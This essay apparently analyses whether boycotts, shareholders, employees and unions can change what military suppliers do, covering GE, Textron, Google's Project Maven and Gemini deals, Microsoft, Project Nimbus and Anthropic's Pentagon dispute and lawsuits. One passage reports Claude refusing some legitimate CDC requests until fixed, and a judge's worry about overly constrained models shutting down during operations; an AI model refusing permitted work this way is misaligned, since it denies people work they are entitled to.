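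In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion, and Infact declared victory the following April. GE called its exit a "business decision", according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*. Plenty of evidence supports GE's version. The Cold War had ended, and an analyst quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* expected defence spending to fall by 5% in real terms within five years. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, reported that people who followed GE saw the sale as typical, because the company readily sold businesses that did not meet its criteria. The boycott may have made the decision easier, but GE had good reasons to sell without it. GE also kept making engines for military aircraft.

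Campaigners against landmines asked companies only to renounce making antipersonnel mines and parts for them. In the 1990s they identified 47 American companies that had made either, and by April 1997 they had persuaded 17 to agree. One was Motorola, whose electronic components had been found in mines. Alliant Techsystems, a specialist arms maker, refused. This is consistent with the idea that companies with civilian customers give in more easily. But the companies that agreed also gave up little business. Mines were a tiny market for parts makers, the United States had banned their export in 1992, and most of the world was about to outlaw them.

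Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them. These weapons scatter many small bombs, and those that don't explode on impact can kill civilians later. Campaigners had pressured Textron's investors for years, with limited success. According to the Dutch peace group PAX, 49 financial institutions had nearly $12.5 billion invested in the company between June 2012 and April 2016. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded Textron in 2009, but the company continued making the weapons for another seven years.

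Textron said in a regulatory filing that it was ending production because orders had fallen and the political climate had made it difficult to get the government approvals that foreign sales required, according to Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*. The US military had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* notes, so Textron depended on exports. In May 2016 the US government suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia because of concern about civilians in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of passing its own ban.

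Human Rights Watch (2016) credits the campaign for Textron's decision, and there is a good case for this, although Textron never admitted it. Evidence of civilian harm in Yemen helped make the exports politically difficult, and without exports there was little business left. The pressure worked mainly through the government, which controlled the sales, and much less through investors or consumers. It also took time to have its full effect, as Textron kept delivering the weapons throughout 2017. The stigma later affected companies that did not make the weapons. Northrop Grumman announced in January 2021 that it would leave a contract to test the shelf life of the government's remaining stocks, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021).

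All four campaigns asked a company to give up a product or a line of business. AI developers sell the armed forces much the same model they sell everyone else, so they have no separate military product, like napalm, to give up. Campaigners would have to ask for limits on use, as Anthropic did, or for an end to military sales. Limits are easier for a company to grant than closing a factory, but much harder for outsiders to verify.

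### Can shareholders do better?

Investors can put pressure on a company by selling their shares, or by keeping them and voting. Selling takes no money from the company directly, because somebody else buys the shares. It hurts only if so many investors refuse to buy that the company finds it harder to raise money, which is unlikely for the largest technology companies. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended its wealth fund's ethical exclusions pending a review of the rules. The government feared that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, over their work for Israel. Size protected these companies more than their usefulness to any army did, because the fund could not follow the stock market without them.

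Shareholders of a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, but directors usually find a large vote embarrassing. Proposals that ask for information generally do better than those that would stop a sale. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies unless the board found that it did not threaten civil rights. It got 2.4% of votes, while a proposal for an independent study of the risks got 27.5%. Both proposals concerned government surveillance rather than weapons.

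Outside shareholders at Alphabet cannot pass a proposal on military AI if the founders oppose it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own special shares with ten votes each, which give them slightly more than half of all votes. A proposal that wins 20% of the total vote might therefore have the support of about 40% of the votes the founders do not control, so the published result greatly understates outside support.

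Palantir's founders have an even more unusual arrangement. A special class of shares keeps their combined vote at just under half, even if they sell much of their stock, and their other shares can take them above half. Critics therefore cannot realistically outvote the founders, and they have no consumer product to boycott because Palantir sells mainly to governments and businesses.

Microsoft has no founder with that kind of control, but shareholder proposals have failed there too. In December 2024, its shareholders rejected a request for a report on the risks of developing weapons. A year later they rejected human-rights proposals, including one on the risks of operating in countries with serious human-rights problems, which Norway's wealth fund supported. Large fund managers often side with management, and many investors want the military revenue. Press coverage has had more effect. In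 September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud.

Companies can also now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, used to review most attempts to exclude a proposal. In November 2025 its staff announced that they would stop reviewing most of these attempts for the coming season, which left companies to decide for themselves and shareholders to sue if they disagreed. The change applies to proposals on any subject, not just those aimed at military suppliers.

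These rules do not help small investors at a private company. By August 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which would let shareholders submit proposals about its military contracts. However, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so outside investors could ask for a report on military work but could not replace directors who refused.

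## Can employees still change what a military supplier does?

Employees can make a military contract harder for a company to keep, and in 2018 Google's employees got it to give one up. Other companies took over the work, and when Google signed a much broader deal in 2026, its staff could not stop it.

### Why a developer listens to its staff

A developer can replace a subscriber much more easily than a senior researcher. Few people know how to train the largest models, and rivals compete hard to hire them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, about as much as one of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards could bring in over a year. If a few such people left over a contract, the company could lose more than the contract pays. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has not had layoffs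 in years because it worries so much about losing staff.

Employees also know things that outsiders don't. Google's first big military AI contract became public in March 2018, after staff had argued about it on an internal mailing list.

Employees' influence over what a military supplier does is mostly indirect. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who described it as pointing out a problem and making a project so burdensome that it is no longer worth pursuing. Protest should therefore work best against a contract that matters little to the company.

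### What the Project Maven protest achieved

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses machine learning to identify objects such as cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Google supplied image classification. Google executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails suggested the executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to cancel Project Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once Google delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and published AI principles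 that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

Google let the contract run out, and it may have had no right to end it sooner. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. Stopping early would probably have been a serious breach, and would have gone on the performance record that officials consult before awarding new contracts. Trope is inferring the terms, since the contract is not public. But if he is right, employees who object after their company has signed can usually hope only for non-renewal. The newer prototype agreements fall outside most of these rules, so a developer's right to leave depends more on what it negotiated.

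The protest did change Google, though less than the signatories wanted. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would continue to work with the military in many other areas. Within three years, according to Trope, Google was using drone images to find corrosion on Navy ships, helping the Air Force maintain aircraft, and sharing in a large CIA cloud contract.

The protest did not stop Project Maven. Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai also joined the project, according to Toh and Mullins. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, has since helped the US military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Most of Palantir's staff joined when the company was already known for military and intelligence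 work, so a similar revolt there was less likely. It is unclear how much time, if any, the Pentagon lost by changing contractors.

The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers to choose from. In 2019 the head of its Defense Innovation Unit, which recruits technology companies, said 60 firms had applied for its latest AI project. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that the industry considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules.

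Frontier models are harder to replace than image classifiers. The Pentagon's AI chief counted only four good enough for national-security work. If staff at all the companies that make them had held out together, the Pentagon would have had trouble finding a substitute. Several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI tried something like this in late February 2026, when they signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging both companies to keep the limits Anthropic was defending. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal almost immediately. After that, Google's managers could argue that refusing would only give the work to a competitor.

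### How Google returned to military work

Google reversed its policy gradually. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal chatbot service running on Google's Gemini. By March 2026 the Pentagon's three million personnel could use Gemini agents on unclassified systems.

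In 2018 Google employees won a published pledge that journalists and staff could compare with later contracts. Google made itself harder to criticise by deleting it. When the company negotiated classified work in 2026, the deal no longer had to comply with the pledge.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse the deal, but Google had signed it by the next day. The signatories to the request included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network with no internet connection, so the only safeguard would be "trust us", in the words of The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

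| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 3,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Rough share of staff at Google's parent company | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| State of the contract when staff wrote | Already running | Under negotiation |
| Google's response | Did not renew | Signed, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military |

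Google's terms with the Pentagon seem weaker than OpenAI's. Google's agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. This comparison covers only the public terms, and OpenAI has published a smaller part of its contract.

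Several things had changed since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from the protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had made employees more worried about their jobs. A DeepMind researcher said Google never told its staff about the negotiations, so many did not know there was anything to oppose. The deal also mattered more to Google than Maven had, since Anthropic's experience had just shown what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon's terms.

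Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried hardest to use the influence of one colleague, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a petition in which more than 250 DeepMind employees asked Dean to fight the deal. Dean helped lead the Gemini project, and Turner thought he could force restrictions by threatening to leave, because Google could not do without him. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in Turner's view he never used his full influence over Google.

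Turner also wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms. He sent them to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed them to policy staff. Junior staff looked at them, but senior staff never replied, Turner recalls in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*. He learned from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. that the deal had been signed, and later resigned.

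Turner may be wrong about Dean, because nobody tested the threat. Even if Google had adopted his terms, the Pentagon could have rejected them, as it had rejected Anthropic's. Dean left Google in August 2026, along with several other prominent researchers, but Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) points instead to problems inside the laboratory.

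Others did resign over the deal. A Google director left in June, complaining that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of these resignations is known to have changed the contract. Resigning also removes an objector from the company, so unless many people leave at once, those who remain may be easier to manage.

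### What a union could win

Some DeepMind employees in London are seeking more lasting influence by forming a union. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In May 2026, 98% of those who voted backed the attempt, but only existing members of the Communication Workers Union could vote.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*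 (2026), or 1,200, according to Steinhorn. A union official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

Winning the ballot would not give employees a say over the Pentagon contract. Under Britain's statutory procedure, an employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind says military contracts fall outside those subjects. British law also protects strikes only when they are mainly about matters such as working conditions, so a strike to end the Pentagon deal would be legally risky. A strike over what individual engineers must work on would probably be easier to defend.

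The union could still help in less formal ways. It would give objectors an organisation that Google cannot shut down the way it can shut down a mailing list, and a strike by people who maintain Gemini could be very expensive for Google. Employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise now, before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too.

### How confidentiality and clearances weaken protest

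Liguori also published DeepMind's employment terms for researchers, which include a lifetime ban on sharing negative opinions about the company. She found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind began looking at changing existing contracts after she publicised it. So an engineer who left over DeepMind's military work may have made it easier for her former colleagues to speak, though she did not affect the work itself.

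Such clauses are common in business, though they rarely last for life, and they have nothing to do with national security. Security clearances do, because only cleared staff, normally US citizens, can work on a classified system. A company can fill those roles with employees who don't object to the work, while the rest of its staff never see how the military uses the model.

A cleared engineer who objects cannot describe classified details to colleagues or a reporter without risking prosecution. Whistleblower laws give some protection, mainly to people who use approved channels. The government can also revoke a clearance, and the holder often loses their job as a result. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have mostly refused to review whether such a decision was justified. Clearances therefore shield the developer from criticism by its own staff, since employees at a similar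 company with no classified work would not face these risks.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's dispute over Israel shows that staff and journalists can influence a military supplier when the company is free to act. Staff had been protesting against Microsoft's work for Israel for months when, on 6 August 2025, the Guardian published its report on Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

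Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers used the company's own records, including accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could act against the unit without adding a new rule.

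Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. He acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue but did not credit the protesters. About a dozen employees were fired or arrested after the protests, according to a caption in The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance*. The press reports were probably decisive, because months of protests had not produced this result. But the protests gave Microsoft another reason to take the reports seriously.

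As with Maven, pressure changed what the supplier did much more than what the military could do. The surveillance could continue elsewhere. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft cut off the unit's access. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel.

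### The Project Nimbus clause

Google and Amazon may not have been free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. In October 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 and Local Call reported, based on leaked documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which carries the +972 report, adds that the ban applies even if the companies change their policies.

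According to the documents, Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to leave, and that human-rights groups would sue them in Europe. The clause was therefore meant to block outside pressure, which makes it the most direct example of a shield in any of these contracts. Protesters can still be heard and embarrass the company, but the company can't give them what they want without breaking its contract and facing the consequences.

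The full contract is not public, and most later coverage relies on the same leak. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, for example, repeats The Guardian's findings without independently confirming them. However, The Times of Israel reported in 2021 that a lawyer for Israel's finance ministry had said publicly that the tender did not allow the companies to shut down services under boycott pressure. That makes this part of the leak quite believable.

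A separate term reportedly requires the companies to send Israel a coded signal if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israel's data and forbids them to disclose the order. The signal would be a payment whose amount corresponds to the telephone code of the court's country. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

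That denial does not settle whether they can suspend Israel's access. Google had earlier told The Intercept that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment at the time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. Google's statement could be accurate even if the leaked clause is real, because Israel may have promised to follow the rules while Google gave up its main way of enforcing them.

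Google responded more harshly to protests over Nimbus than to the Maven letter. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices in New York and California. Google said they had disrupted work, while the protest group said some of them had not taken part. American employers can generally fire people for occupying an office, whatever they are protesting, so the dismissals alone do not show that having a military customer gave Google special protection.

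### Resignations and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff got a quicker response than Google's. The company tightened its surveillance terms within days of their objections and the QuitGPT boycott. But OpenAI had published its deal and defended it in public, whereas Google's managers said so little that some of their staff did not hear of the protest letter.

Few people are known to have left OpenAI over the deal. Nolan counts at least one senior employee. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work for OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on 7 March. She said the company should have thought harder about surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and about weapons that kill without human approval. She left even though OpenAI had already changed the surveillance terms.

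In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

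Neither side links the dismissals to OpenAI's defence work. The dispute is about confidential information and safety research, and a developer with no military customer could have dismissed the three on the same grounds. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Even so, colleagues who object to the Pentagon contract now have a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

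## Does the tie protect a developer or put it under government control?

Staff at Google and OpenAI could not stop their companies from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's management refused them in February 2026, and a day later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what the government can do to a supplier that disobeys it.

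### From a contract dispute to a government-wide ban

Much of the public evidence comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department of Defense had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for this work so the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

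These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, it might never have found out if the Department had broken one.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil chatbot service. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing any lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put that term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

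Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Their emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

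Trump posted his order to the agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, and gave the Department and others up to six months to phase Claude out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that the Department had designated it under two laws. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

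### Could the government have forced Anthropic to supply Claude?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it is unclear whether doing so would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules for priority government orders generally let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without the two limits. But Hegseth's department already had the model and objected mainly to the contract, so it could have replied that it was not asking for a new product.

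The two threats are also hard to reconcile, because the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. Lin took this as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth may have been bargaining, since either threat would push Anthropic to sign. Even so, officials were prepared to use emergency powers to win a dispute over contract wording.

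### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges to the two laws go to different courts. Hickey explains that a company excluded under the 2018 procurement security law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The older law has no such procedure, so Anthropic sued in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

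| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might sabotage the product | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a military system. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government first argued that the company might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Department tests each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no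 riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

The First Amendment generally forbids the government from punishing criticism. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the sanctions, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. The government's only analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the two limits had been in force for two years before anyone called them a security risk. She concluded that the government had retaliated unlawfully.

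She also found serious procedural faults. The law required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would not work, and he never did. The Department's own rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

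The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

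Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody had intended to obstruct the agency. But the military used a different version, and other companies' models can also refuse legitimate requests.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). The central question in her dissent was whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that it did, but the description is almost certainly missing a "not", since that view would have supported the majority.

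The different definitions explain only part of the conflict between the rulings. The same First Amendment applies in both courts, so the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Anthropic had already been discussing the dispute publicly for weeks, and Michael complained about that directly in his memo.

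Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a reason to stop using Claude, but it does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for its accounts. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic fits those wider measures better. The D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on them because its case concerned only the designation under the 2018 law.

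The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems, including when contractors supply it, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings. Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. The government's earlier appeal, against her temporary order of March, had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

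### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the country fights, but have no say over Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, Anthropic suggested a terrible way to run an urgent operation.

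Amodei agreed that the government, not companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a company can still decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to certify an engine for an aircraft it was not designed for without taking over the air force's decisions.

An any-lawful-use term is less democratic than it sounds, because the executive branch itself interprets many of the laws that Congress writes, sometimes in secret. No general US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main rules on them are in a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can change. "Any lawful use" can therefore mean any use that the Pentagon allows itself. But a company's own limits are a weak substitute for law, because its executives can drop them, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

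The dispute was about whether the government could do more than stop buying Claude. The two sides mostly agreed that the Pentagon could stop. Amodei had offered to help it switch, and Lin left it free to choose another supplier. Claude also reached the military through other contractors, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it. That problem, which Michael's memo never mentioned, is a reason to ban Claude from Pentagon systems but not to ban unrelated business.

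The main objection to the designation is that it could frighten every other supplier. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a fair process. Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

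The designation's deterrent effect on other companies is hard to measure. The eight companies in the May agreements accepted lawful-use terms, but some might have done so anyway. The briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit provide limited evidence. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed in support of Anthropic, but no rival frontier developer did so in its own name. Fear could explain that, but so could self-interest, since Anthropic's exclusion created business for its competitors.

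### The cost to Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some customers pulled back before Lin's temporary order of 26 March. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's actions. 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., dropped a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

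Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most its Pentagon award could have paid in a year. The government's power over the company therefore came much more from its ability to scare away other customers than from its own spending.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and by November investors valued the company at more than $1.5 trillion. The government told Lin that this growth showed the sanctions had done little damage. She replied that her order had blocked them, so the growth could not show what harm they would have caused. She is right about the wider bans, but the designation under the 2018 law remained in force throughout, so exclusion from Pentagon work alone did not cripple Anthropic. The company says this designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters,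 but outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

The Pentagon took about six months to replace Claude. It gave its offices 180 days to remove the model, and OpenAI's deal provided a substitute. By September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System. The speed suggests that military users could manage without Claude, but it doesn't show that the replacements were as good.

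Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, was apparently harder to do without. In April the company offered it to government partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA had begun deploying it, even though the NSA is part of the Department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk. Senior White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together. Its usefulness gave Anthropic some bargaining power and a gradual phase-out, but did not prevent the designation.

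### Weaker public accountability and stronger government control

The Anthropic case shows that a military tie can make a developer both less accountable to the public and more dependent on the government. While the tie lasted, neither the public nor Anthropic could see how the military used Claude. The government punished the company, but not for any harm Claude had done to the public. Amodei has said that if the military had used Claude in connection with the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, it would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits. The sanctions did not help establish whether the military had used Claude in that way.

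The government punished Anthropic without first giving it a fair hearing. The president and Hegseth announced the punishment before officials had written the risk assessment, and the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

The government has treated xAI very differently, asking a court to dismiss the pollution case against it partly because the military uses Grok. The two cases suggest that a supplier's protection depends on its interests matching the administration's. But these are only two cases, and politics affected both. Anthropic had often criticised the administration's policies, while Elon Musk had helped Trump win the presidency.

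The dispute made some military business more open. The government filed its entire official record on the public docket, including emails in which Amodei and Michael exchanged contract language. The Intercept, by contrast, had to sue for redacted contracts. Developers on good terms with the Pentagon have little reason to start a lawsuit that would expose their negotiations, so the public may learn the most about a developer's military ties when the relationship breaks down.

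### How China compares

Chinese law gives the state broader power to demand help from companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. These duties do not depend on a contract, so a Chinese developer could not reliably avoid them by writing limits like Anthropic's into its terms.

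The American government can also compel companies to help. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets it order communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, but a company can challenge such an order before a special court. The Chinese laws also tell officials to act within the law, but a company has far less chance of stopping them if they don't. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and the country's Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in areas such as national defence.

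Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, shows what can happen after a company's leader criticises the government, although it was not a military supplier. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly attacked China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, authorities stopped Ant's stock-market listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Regulators had legitimate concerns about Ant's lending, but no independent court examined whether Ma's speech was the real reason for stopping the listing. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months and later gave up control of the company.

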